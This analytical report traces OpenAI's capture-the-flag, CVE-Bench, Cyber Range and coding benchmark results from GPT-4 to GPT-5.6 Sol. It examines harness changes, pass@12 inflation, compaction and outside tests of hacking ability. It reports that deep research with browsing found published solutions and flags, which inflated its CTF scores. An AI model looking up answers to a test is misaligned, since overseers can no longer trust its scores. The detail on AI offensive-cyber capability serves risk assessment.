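Small differences between scores above about 80% on SWE-bench Verified mean very little. A large gap, such as Mythos Preview's 13 points over Opus 4.6, probably reflects real improvement, although the exact size of that improvement is uncertain. The test is saturated at 96% or 97%, so Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

SWE-bench Pro can still show the direction of change between two models from one developer, if the harness stayed the same and blocked access to the original fixes. The evidence weakens above roughly 70%, because a model that solved only the sound tasks would score about that much. Comparing two models on Terminal-Bench requires that both ran the same version with the same time limits.

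## What did OpenAI report from GPT-4 to GPT-5?

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 contains no CTF score. OpenAI relied instead on outside security specialists, who found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code and help write convincing phishing messages, but did badly at turning a vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-4's coding results are not much more reliable, because its score on SWE-bench Lite varied tenfold depending on the harness. OpenAI was publishing CTF percentages by the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), so both kinds of score can be tracked from that release.

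### The scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 CTF challenges in four categories, with 10 attempts per challenge. In 2025 it described the set as over 100 challenges in five categories and gave each model 12 attempts per challenge. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, *GPT-4.5 System Card* and *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, all from the first half of 2025.

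Besides SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported results on two other coding tests, OpenAI PRs and SWE-Lancer. In OpenAI PRs, the model must reproduce a code change that an employee made to one of the company's internal repositories, and hidden tests grade the result. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance jobs with real prices. Some are programming tasks, and in the others, called manager tasks, the model picks the best of several proposed solutions.

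CTF scores are in the order high school / collegiate / professional, with 12 attempts and no web browsing unless otherwise noted in the row. A dash means no score is listed.

| Release | CTF | SWE-bench Verified | Other coding tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Aug 2024 (10 attempts) | 19 / 0 / 1% | 33.2% (500 tasks) | – | – |
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | 50 / 25 / 16% | – | – | CTF rose from GPT-4o |
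| o1, Dec 2024 | 46 / 13 / 13% | About 48% | SWE-Lancer manager tasks: $137,125 | Both rose from GPT-4o; CTF fell from o1-preview |
| o3-mini, Jan 2025 | Below deep research at the upper two levels | Below o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI PRs: low | – |
| Deep research, Feb 2025 | 82 / 55 / 47% | 68% | OpenAI PRs: 30 points above o1 | Both rose from o1 |
| Deep research with browsing | 92 / 91 / 70% | 68% | – | Only CTF rose from the row above |
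| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | 53 / 16 / 2% | – | – | CTF fell from deep research, and coding probably did too |
| o3, Apr 2025 | 89 / 68 / 59% | 69.1% | OpenAI PRs: 44% | Both rose from deep research, coding only slightly |
| o4-mini, Apr 2025 | 80 / 55 / 41% | Above deep research | OpenAI PRs: 39% | Only coding rose from deep research |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (new CTF set) | Close to o3 | No improvement | – | Neither rose from o3 |
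| GPT-5, Aug 2025 (new CTF set) | Close to o3, lower at professional level | 74.9% | OpenAI PRs: highest so far | Only coding rose from o3 |

OpenAI reported CTF scores as pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and SWE-bench scores as pass@1, the success rate of individual attempts. It published both measures for deep research's CTF run with browsing, in which the model scored 70% on the professional challenges at pass@12 but only 29.6% at pass@1.

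### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI (2024) trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. CTF scores rose sharply with the first of these models, o1-preview. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%.

The two extra attempts can't explain this rise. On average, each further attempt adds less to a pass@k score than the one before, so going from 10 attempts to 12 can raise the score by at most a fifth, which would have taken GPT-4o from 19% to 22.8%. The change in the task set may have contributed, but it could account for the whole rise only if it made the challenges far easier.

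Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 46% of high school, 13% of collegiate and 13% of professional challenges. It scored below o1-preview at every level, and its collegiate score was just over half of o1-preview's. Both models had 12 attempts at each challenge, and o1 could use its tools up to 60 times per attempt.

OpenAI gives o1's coding score only as a comparison in the deep research card, where 68% on SWE-bench Verified is "an uplift of 20% over o1". The company usually means percentage points by such phrases, which puts o1 at about 48%. GPT-4o's 33.2% came from the full set of 500 tasks, of which it solved 166. Even if all 166 were in the later 477-task subset, its score there would be only 34.8%, so the choice of subset doesn't explain the difference. The capture-the-flag and coding scores therefore both rose between GPT-4o and o1, but the test conditions were too loosely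 matched to say by how much.

### Deep research, and what browsing did to the scores

Deep research is a version of ChatGPT that searches the web and writes long reports. Even without web access it was far ahead of o1 on CTFs, by 36, 42 and 34 points at the three levels. OpenAI had repaired some of the challenges since testing o1, and warns that o1's score may be too low as a result. But it had changed fewer than 10% of them. Repairs on that scale can explain less than ten points of the average gain, which was at least 34. (OpenAI itself calls the collegiate score "nearly 3x higher" than o1's, while the published figures of 55% and 13% make it more than four times as high.)

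The coding scores also rose, but OpenAI had changed its SWE-bench harness. It tested models before o3-mini with Agentless, a public harness that gave each model five tries at producing a patch. It averaged the results over the tries that produced one, so empty answers lowered a model's score only if all five were empty. From o3-mini on, OpenAI used an internal harness built for repeated editing and debugging, and averaged over four tries. Some of the 20-point gain over o1 may come from this change.

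The other coding tests suggest that most of the improvement was real. Deep research beat o1 by 30 points on OpenAI PRs, and OpenAI estimates that a grading correction accounted for only one to five points. It also solved nearly three times as many SWE-Lancer programming tasks. This is the period's strongest case of hacking and coding scores rising together.

With browsing on, the collegiate CTF score rose from 55% to 91% and the professional score from 47% to 70%. OpenAI read the attempts and found many in which the model had come across published solutions, sometimes including the flag itself. After OpenAI removed the attempts that had benefited from hints or solutions, the share of successful attempts fell from 56.8% to 39% at collegiate level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. These lower scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. OpenAI had to use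 pass@1 for this check because some challenges no longer had 12 clean attempts.

Browsing did not raise deep research's coding scores. The model scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified with and without browsing, and did slightly worse on SWE-Lancer's programming tasks when it could search. A chart that used the browsing scores would therefore show CTF scores rising much faster than coding scores between o1 and deep research, but a good part of that gap came from looking up answers. OpenAI left browsing results out of its main CTF charts from April 2025.

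### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as deep research. It was the company's largest language model and had broader world knowledge than its predecessors, but it lacked the o-series' training in extended reasoning. If hacking and coding depend on the same abilities, GPT-4.5 should have scored lower than the o-series on both.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional-level hacking challenges, close to GPT-4o's 1% and well below o1's 13%. At the two easier levels it did slightly better than o1, with 53% against 46% and 16% against 13%. This may be because the easier challenges require knowing a standard technique, while the professional ones need a longer search. The system card has no analysis by type of challenge that would confirm this.

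The coding evidence is consistent with this but less precise. OpenAI says GPT-4.5 performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of its risk tests, which include the coding tests. It also rated GPT-4.5 "low" for autonomy, whereas it had just rated deep research "medium" because of that model's SWE-bench Verified score. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 on its own autonomy and AI research tasks and placed it between GPT-4o and o1, which is also where GPT-4.5's professional CTF score falls. These results support the idea that CTF and coding skills improve together, except on the easier CTF challenges.

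### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, o3 scored 89%, 68% and 59% on the CTF set, 7 to 13 points more than deep research without browsing. OpenAI attributes the improvement over earlier o-series models to better use of tools and of long attempts. The coding gain was much smaller. The card's headline figure of 71% on SWE-bench Verified is for a "helpful-only" version, an internal model that OpenAI trained to answer even unsafe requests. Based on the lead that OpenAI later reported for GPT-5, the released o3 scored 69.1%, which is about five more of the 477 tasks than deep research solved. OpenAI had built deep research on a version of o3, so a similar coding score is not surprising, and the larger CTF gain may be partly due to how OpenAI tuned each product.

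The smaller o4-mini shows the opposite pattern. It scored higher than deep research on SWE-bench Verified, but on capture-the-flag challenges it scored two points lower at the high-school level, the same at the collegiate level and six points lower at the professional level. With 16 attempts per challenge, a few lucky successes could produce differences of that size.

Measured progress in coding over this period also depends on the test. o4-mini clearly outscored o1 on SWE-bench Verified, but o1 was still the highest earner on SWE-Lancer's manager tasks, with $137,125. o4-mini earned at most $14,250 on those tasks because it often misjudged the cause of the fault and chose the wrong proposal. OpenAI attributes o3-mini's low score on OpenAI PRs partly to a tendency to call tools in the wrong format.

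### The new CTF set of July 2025

OpenAI switched to its rebuilt CTF set when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a browser and a computer for the user. The new set is harder and has a more even mix of challenge types at each level.

OpenAI reports that scores drop by roughly 30–50% on the new set, which could be relative to the old score or in percentage points. The drop is probably relative, because o4-mini had solved only 41% of the old professional challenges and could not have lost 50 points. If so, o3's professional score fell from 59% to between 30% and 41%. That is consistent with the 27% OpenAI later reported for GPT-5, which did slightly worse than o3 at professional level.

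The series break therefore lowered an unchanged model's score by about 18 to 30 points. By comparison, o3 led deep research by 12 points at the same level. Joining the old and new scores into one line would make OpenAI's models appear to get much worse at hacking in the summer of 2025.

On the new set, OpenAI found little difference between ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini. The agent scored slightly higher on collegiate challenges and slightly lower on the other two levels. OpenAI also reported no improvement in software engineering or AI research.

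### GPT-5: better at coding, level at hacking

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The version it tested for risk, gpt-5-thinking, scored about the same as o3 on the CTF set. OpenAI names ChatGPT agent as the best model on collegiate challenges and o3 as the best on professional ones, and concludes that GPT-5 did not appear to improve on earlier releases. These scores are too unstable for the slight drop below o3 to mean much, but a large gain would have been visible.

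GPT-5's coding scores improved, except on SWE-Lancer, where ChatGPT agent still scored higher. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 5.8 points above o3, and had the highest score on OpenAI PRs. METR estimated that it could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person two and a quarter hours, compared with one and a half hours for o3, although the estimate for GPT-5 ranged from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. OpenAI describes the progress on these tests as modest overall.

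GPT-5 is thus the first release since GPT-4o to show a clear gain in coding but none in hacking on OpenAI's own tests. Both comparisons with o3 are reasonably sound because OpenAI gave the two models the same tasks and the same number of attempts.

The same card reports a result that fits poorly with the flat CTF score. Pattern Labs, the outside security company, tested GPT-5 on what seems to be nearly the same set of 36 challenges it had used to test o3 in April.

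| Pattern Labs' tests | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 51% |
| Simulated network attacks, average success | 29% | 49% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, average success | 29% | 35% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, was more reliable on those both could solve, and made progress on hard ones without finishing them. Pattern Labs still judged that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Most of the improvement was in network attacks, which OpenAI's CTF categories hardly cover, so both results could be correct. By November, Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, had a larger collection of challenges, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*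 (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved one of the six hard ones.

### Outside evidence that GPT-5 could do more

A week after the launch, the security company XBOW published a much more favourable result. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes how GPT-5 performed in the company's product. The product gives the model tools designed for language models and has a central coordinator direct it alongside agents that specialise in particular kinds of weakness.

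With GPT-5, the success rate of XBOW's product on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. In single runs on live systems, the product with GPT-5 found 70% of the weaknesses that the previous set-up had found, while the previous set-up found only 23% of those found with GPT-5. When XBOW repeated a public demonstration on HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite hackers to test their systems, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps it took to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17.

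The older set-up in these comparisons combined Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, so the 24-point gain doesn't measure progress from o3 to GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler call GPT-5 substantially more capable than any model they had used and say o3 was a disappointment in their system, but they give no score for o3. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its platform brings out abilities that OpenAI missed, and outsiders can't rerun its internal benchmark. The finding that a specialised harness gets much more out of GPT-5 is still plausible, because OpenAI had itself warned that better tooling could raise its results substantially.

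Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, entered GPT-5 in live competitions instead. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, report these placings:

| Competition | GPT-5's place | Active teams |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifiers | 25th | 368 |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifiers | 43rd | 518 |

The ASIS event was one of the most highly rated of the year, and GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It was in the top three for a third of the contest. The organisers wrote the challenges for these events, so the model could not have memorised solutions, which is an advantage over OpenAI's set of older public challenges.

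Palisade's staff either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT and asked for a full solution, or used the Codex coding tool. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution, which it corrected once staff showed it the error message. Staff therefore relayed messages between the model and the challenge, but by Palisade's account they contributed no ideas. The three solutions that the report examines in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, a different version from the one in OpenAI's CTF tests. GPT-5 Pro took 20 to 35 minutes on each. The median team took almost six hours on one of these challenges, but Reworr and colleagues count from the moment of publication, so that figure includes time the team spent on other problems.

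A contest placing is also hard to compare with a percentage score. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across all three events, and its finish ahead of 93% of the active teams at ASIS depended as much on how few challenges most teams solved as on how many it solved. A model could do this well and still fail most of OpenAI's professional set. The placings are good evidence that GPT-5 was a strong player, but nobody entered o3 in the same contests, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was stronger than o3. The Pattern Labs comparison is better evidence on that question than either outside report, and it suggests that GPT-5 had improved at hacking in ways that OpenAI's CTF set did not detect.

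## Why did OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rise from 27% to 76% in three months?

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in August 2025. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI built for long programming jobs, solved 76%. On 10 December, OpenAI cited both figures in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) as its example of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks, and predicted that later models would continue on the same trajectory.

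Both scores are pass@12 on the CTF set that OpenAI rebuilt in July. OpenAI lists changes to its cyber tests with each release, and mentions none to the CTF set after July. But the newer model could keep working after filling its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The two releases are therefore not a comparable pair, and some of the 49-point rise may come from how OpenAI ran the test. The December post doesn't mention this difference.

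### The models in between

GPT-5-Codex, released in September, helps show when the score rose. It is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained further on real programming tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports a "significant improvement" on CTF challenges but gives no number. OpenAI later included the model in a chart, and *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review of the November release, puts the model's score at 50%. That figure is probably accurate, since the review's SWE-Lancer numbers are within a point of those OpenAI published.

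GPT-5-Codex accounted for 23 of the 49 points. Training to work across several context windows can't explain that gain, because OpenAI describes the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to do so. Extra training on programming is a more likely cause, although OpenAI says little about the harness it used for GPT-5-Codex, which could also have affected the score.

OpenAI does not state a CTF percentage in text for GPT-5.1, its general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes one sharp jump with GPT-5-Codex and another with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so GPT-5.1 probably added little on this test. GPT-5.1 also passed fewer cyber range scenarios than GPT-5-Codex.

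GPT-5.1's position is clearer on CVE-Bench, the public test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 8 points above GPT-5.1 Thinking and 11 below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% in the review, which would put GPT-5.1 Thinking at about 61%.

### How compaction works

During a long task, the context window fills up with the instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it has run and everything those commands printed. Compaction makes room for more. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it works like this:

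1. The model works on the task until the session approaches the limit of the context window.
2. It prunes the history of the session and keeps the most important parts.
3. It continues in a fresh window that starts with the shortened history.
4. It repeats the process each time the window fills, until it has finished the task.

A harness can shorten any model's session history, but the model may then lose a detail it needs later. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with a shortened history, so it should be better at choosing what to keep and continuing the work afterwards. The company says the model has worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. For the cyber tests, OpenAI let it use up to 10 context windows.

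Security tasks fill a context window quickly. OpenAI says that most of them require the model to explore many different paths, and that the commands it runs can produce verbose logs. A model with one window may run out of space before it reaches the path that works. With compaction, it can discard the logs from a failed approach, keep a note that the approach failed, and try something else. OpenAI compares this way of searching for vulnerabilities to brute force.

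OpenAI says the model's improved ability to handle long tasks is one of the main causes of its higher cyber scores. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's Fouad Matin calls the ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the growing risk. He adds that a defended system would catch this kind of brute-force attack "pretty easily". OpenAI's CTF challenges don't test whether a defender would notice the model, so it can keep trying and use up only computing time.

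Compaction also lets a model do more work within the 12 attempts that pass@12 allows. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use up to 120 context windows on each challenge, compared with 12 for GPT-5 if it had one window per attempt.

### Coding scores over the same period

OpenAI's launch post compares GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the previous coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex, not with GPT-5. The table shows the results of that comparison next to the cyber scores. The CTF score for GPT-5-Codex, both CVE-Bench scores, and both scores on OpenAI PRs (the company's internal pull-request test) come from the review.

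| Test | Earlier score | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF, pass@12 | GPT-5: 27%; GPT-5-Codex: 50% | 76% | Up to 10 windows for the newest model |
| CVE-Bench, pass@1 | 53% (earlier model not named) | 80% | 34 of the 40 challenges; up to 10 windows for the newest model |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1-Codex: 73.7% | 77.9% | All 500 tasks; High effort, then Extra High with compaction |
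| SWE-Lancer programming tasks, pass@1 | GPT-5.1-Codex: 66.3% | 79.9% | High effort, then Extra High with compaction |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex: 52.8% | 58.1% | High effort, then Extra High with compaction; run in Codex |
| OpenAI PRs | 45% (earlier model not named) | 53% | Command-line tools and Python; hidden tests |

Every coding score rose, but by much less than the CTF score. Part of the 4.2-point increase on SWE-bench Verified comes from Extra High effort, a setting OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that lets the model reason for longer before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison lists the model's score at the ordinary High setting as 76.5%, which is 2.8 points above GPT-5.1-Codex at High. The new setting added the other 1.4 points. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than GPT-5.1-Codex at medium effort while using 30% fewer thinking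 tokens, which is good evidence that the model itself had improved.

A direct comparison with GPT-5 is less exact because GPT-5's 74.9% covers only 477 tasks. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is between 1.8 and 6.4 points, without adjusting for effort and compaction.

SWE-bench Verified may also understate the progress in coding. About 16% of its tasks are faulty, so a model that scores 75% has little room to improve legitimately. Compaction also probably helps little on this benchmark, because most of the fixes are short. The score on SWE-Lancer, which includes whole features as well as repairs, rose by 13.6 points. Compaction may help with longer programming jobs much as it does with CTF challenges, but OpenAI doesn't report a SWE-Lancer score without compaction.

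PaperBench tests whether models can replicate AI research papers by writing and running code. On a 10-paper subset, scores rose from 24% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. OpenAI describes the improvement across its tests of AI research and engineering as modest.

### Irregular found no improvement in hacking

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own challenges before release. It found "similar or slightly reduced" cyber ability compared with GPT-5.

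| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-5 solved 29 of the 41 challenges and the newer model solved 26. A difference of three could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence of a decline. But a model that had improved as much as OpenAI's CTF scores suggest should have solved many more challenges than GPT-5.

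GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged a 37% success rate in simulated network attacks, 41% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 43% in evading detection. In August, GPT-5 had averaged 49%, 35% and 51% respectively. Irregular had more challenges by November, so these averages are less reliable for comparison than the counts in the table.

OpenAI points out that Irregular did not make full use of compaction, because it had the necessary software but too little time to experiment with it extensively. The review calls it "weird" that the outside result showed no improvement. It also quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who hoped that OpenAI's safety committee was asking why the company couldn't wait a few more days for Irregular to try compaction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have had a similar concern, since it recommended that the company continue making sure outside testers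 bring out what its models can do.

Missing compaction could explain why the newer model did no better than GPT-5-Codex would have. It doesn't readily explain why the newer model did no better than GPT-5, because GPT-5-Codex had already scored 23 points above GPT-5 on OpenAI's set. Irregular's challenges may require different skills, or OpenAI's coding models may perform best in OpenAI's own tools.

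A later test by Irregular is consistent with the idea that the November set-up limited the model's score. In December, Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge, with compaction on and effort at Extra High. OpenAI reports an average success rate of 79% in network attacks, although Irregular ran only medium and hard challenges. Both the model and the settings had changed, so this result can't show how much compaction contributed.

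### METR and Apollo tested compaction on other tasks

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 15 minutes according to OpenAI's card (2 hours 17 minutes in METR's own report), with a similarly wide interval. METR calls the increase of about 20% on-trend.

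The intervals overlap almost completely, but the comparison is more reliable than that overlap suggests. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same way. For example, both estimates rose by about 28% when METR removed seven problematic tasks. A modest improvement is therefore most likely.

METR also tested a simple harness with automatic compaction, which did worse than its usual harness in preliminary results. The model's estimated time horizon fell below an hour in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. METR could not run exactly the same tasks in each harness, and it had spent much less time refining the one with compaction. Codex may also need a larger token budget, a possibility that *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raises about METR's later tests. In the November evaluation, though, METR allowed 32 million tokens per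 attempt in its usual harness and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, repeated some of its tests with compaction. It chose task settings in which at least one earlier attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. OpenAI reports that performance improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. Compaction therefore doesn't raise scores on every long task, but it may do so on CTF challenges, where a model can safely discard most of what it has read.

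### How much did pass@12 magnify the gain?

A small improvement per attempt can produce a large rise in pass@12. If every challenge were equally difficult for a given model, a score of 27% would mean a 2.6% chance of success on each attempt, and 76% would mean 11.2%. Pass@1 would have risen about fourfold, but by fewer than nine percentage points.

This is an extreme case, because real challenges vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, a model that solved the same challenges every time would gain as much at pass@1 as at pass@12. Deep research's scores with browsing, 70% at pass@12 and 29.6% at pass@1, fall between these extremes. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similarly inconsistent, its gain at pass@1 was well below 49 points but probably more than nine.

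CVE-Bench results suggest that the improvement was large even without this effect. On that benchmark, which OpenAI scores at pass@1, the review reports a rise from 53% to 80%, or about nine more of the 34 challenges. Pass@12 therefore can't have created the CTF gain, though it probably exaggerates it, especially when compared with coding scores measured at pass@1.

### Was it the model or the harness?

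The strongest evidence that the model itself improved is that the score rose to 50% with GPT-5-Codex, before OpenAI had trained any model to use compaction. The coding results at equal effort also support this. GPT-5.2 Thinking provides some further support. OpenAI judged its cyber ability to be around the same level as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and when explaining why it scored lower on CVE-Bench, OpenAI singled out the older model's ability to use several context windows. Improvements in the model evidently made up much of the difference.

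The same CVE-Bench result suggests that the extra windows helped, since GPT-5.2 Thinking was still 11 points behind. Outside tests of GPT-5 had already shown that its 27% was a poor measure of its ability. XBOW got far better results from it with specialised tools, and Reworr and colleagues found it competitive with strong human teams. Some of the later rise may therefore reflect ability that GPT-5 already had but OpenAI's test did not bring out.

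Most plausibly, training improved the model first, and compaction then let it work for longer. If the 50% figure is right, at most 26 of the 49 points came with the release that introduced compaction, and some of those 26 probably came from other training. The combined gain matters for assessing risk because Codex users get the model and compaction together. It is less useful for judging whether hacking skill grew faster than coding skill, because longer working time may help much more on one test than on the other.

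OpenAI could settle most of this by running GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same professional challenges, first with one context window and then with ten. The tools, reasoning effort, safeguards and number of attempts would have to stay the same. The scores with one window would show how much the models had improved, and each model's gain from ten windows would show how much compaction added. The harness would have to summarise for the older models, so a larger gain for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would also show the value of training a model to do its own summarising.

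A separate test should check how much of the benefit comes from letting the model do more work. Ten context windows let a model process up to ten times as much text as one, and ten fresh attempts with one window each would process about the same amount. If GPT-5 did nearly as well with 120 one-window attempts as with 12 ten-window attempts, the benefit would come mainly from the extra work. OpenAI should report pass@1 as well as pass@12 for every run, with far more than 16 attempts per challenge, and Irregular could repeat the comparison on challenges that OpenAI had not used.

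## What did OpenAI report from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra?

From December 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI tested its main models' cyber skills on professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, the web attacks in CVE-Bench, and the Cyber Range, its own collection of emulated networks. By July 2026, models were scoring so high that OpenAI had replaced the CTF set and no longer listed the Cyber Range. It had also dropped Monorepo-Bench, its internal coding test. The releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 are therefore fairly easy to compare with one another, but few scores allow comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

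### The scores up to GPT-5.6 Sol

Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI plots many of the results in charts and describes them in the text only with phrases such as "slightly higher". The table gives a number wherever OpenAI stated one.

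| Release | Professional CTF | CVE-Bench, pass@1 | Cyber Range | Coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | Below GPT-5.2-Codex | About 69% | 7 of 11 | OpenAI PRs: same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Dec 2025 | Highest to that date | 87% | 8 of 11, later 8 of 15 | OpenAI PRs: same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Monorepo-Bench: close to GPT-5.2-Codex |
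| GPT-5.4 Thinking, Mar 2026 | 88.23% | 86.27% | 11 of 15 | Monorepo-Bench: 59.33%; SWE-bench Pro: 57.7%; Terminal-Bench 2.0: 75.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | Saturated | Slightly above earlier models | 14 of 15 | Monorepo-Bench: slightly above GPT-5.4; SWE-bench Pro: reportedly about one point above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 96.7% (new set) | Slightly above earlier models | Not listed | Monorepo-Bench dropped |

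The CTF scores for models up to GPT-5.5 are pass@12 from 16 attempts. The 69% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is an estimate. OpenAI reported that the model scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which a review put at 80%.

Monorepo-Bench replaced OpenAI PRs in February 2026. Both tests consist of changes to OpenAI's own code, but OpenAI does not say whether the tasks are the same. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 53% on OpenAI PRs is therefore not comparable with GPT-5.4's 59.33% on Monorepo-Bench.

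### Why three cyber tests?

Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, which it measures with the CTF set; automating an attack from start to finish, which it measures with the Cyber Range; and working consistently, which it measures with CVE-Bench. A model has to do very well on all three tests to count as High, but OpenAI says that even this is not sufficient proof of High ability.

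GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

In CVE-Bench, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a web application that it can reach only over a network. OpenAI gives it a general description of the goal, but neither the source code nor a description of the weakness. Three runs of 34 challenges make 102 attempts, so it is possible to work out the number of successes behind each percentage:

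- GPT-5.3-Codex: 92 of 102
- GPT-5.2-Codex: 89 of 102
- GPT-5.4 Thinking: 88 of 102
- GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4: 85 of 102

OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex as a sign of greater consistency and a potential indicator of High ability, but the lead is only three attempts. A score near 90% would have a standard error of about three percentage points even if all 102 attempts were independent, and attempts at the same challenge are not.

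The scores also don't match OpenAI's account of its threshold. In December, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex's performance on CVE-Bench was not consistent enough for High. In March, it wrote that GPT-5.4 met every threshold, although GPT-5.4 had one fewer success than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI may have moved the threshold, or the 87% may come from a later, better run than the one in December. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published the threshold.

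### How the Cyber Range grew

OpenAI introduced the Cyber Range with o3 in April 2025, when it had two scenarios. It had five by the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI expanded and reorganised it again in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI added two scenarios in December, for a total of 11, and another four in February 2026.

In each Cyber Range scenario, the model receives an abstract goal and has to plan and carry out an attack that combines several exploits. It passes if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and its score is the share of scenarios passed (pass@16). The networks are more realistic than CTF challenges, but they have no defenders and less clutter than a real network.

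Because the number of scenarios changed, one model can have several scores. Removing the two scenarios added in December leaves nine, presumably the ones OpenAI used in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven of those nine (78%). It passed both December scenarios, which raised its score to 9 of 11 (81.8%), but failed all four added in February, which lowered it to 9 of 15 (60%).

This makes the headline figures hard to compare. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 81.8% in December and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% in February, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed every scenario that the older model passed, plus three more. The next table counts the scenarios by when OpenAI added them.

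| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 added in Feb 2026 | All 15 | Older scenarios without Leaked Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not run | 47% | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53.3% | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 73.3% | 10 of 10 |
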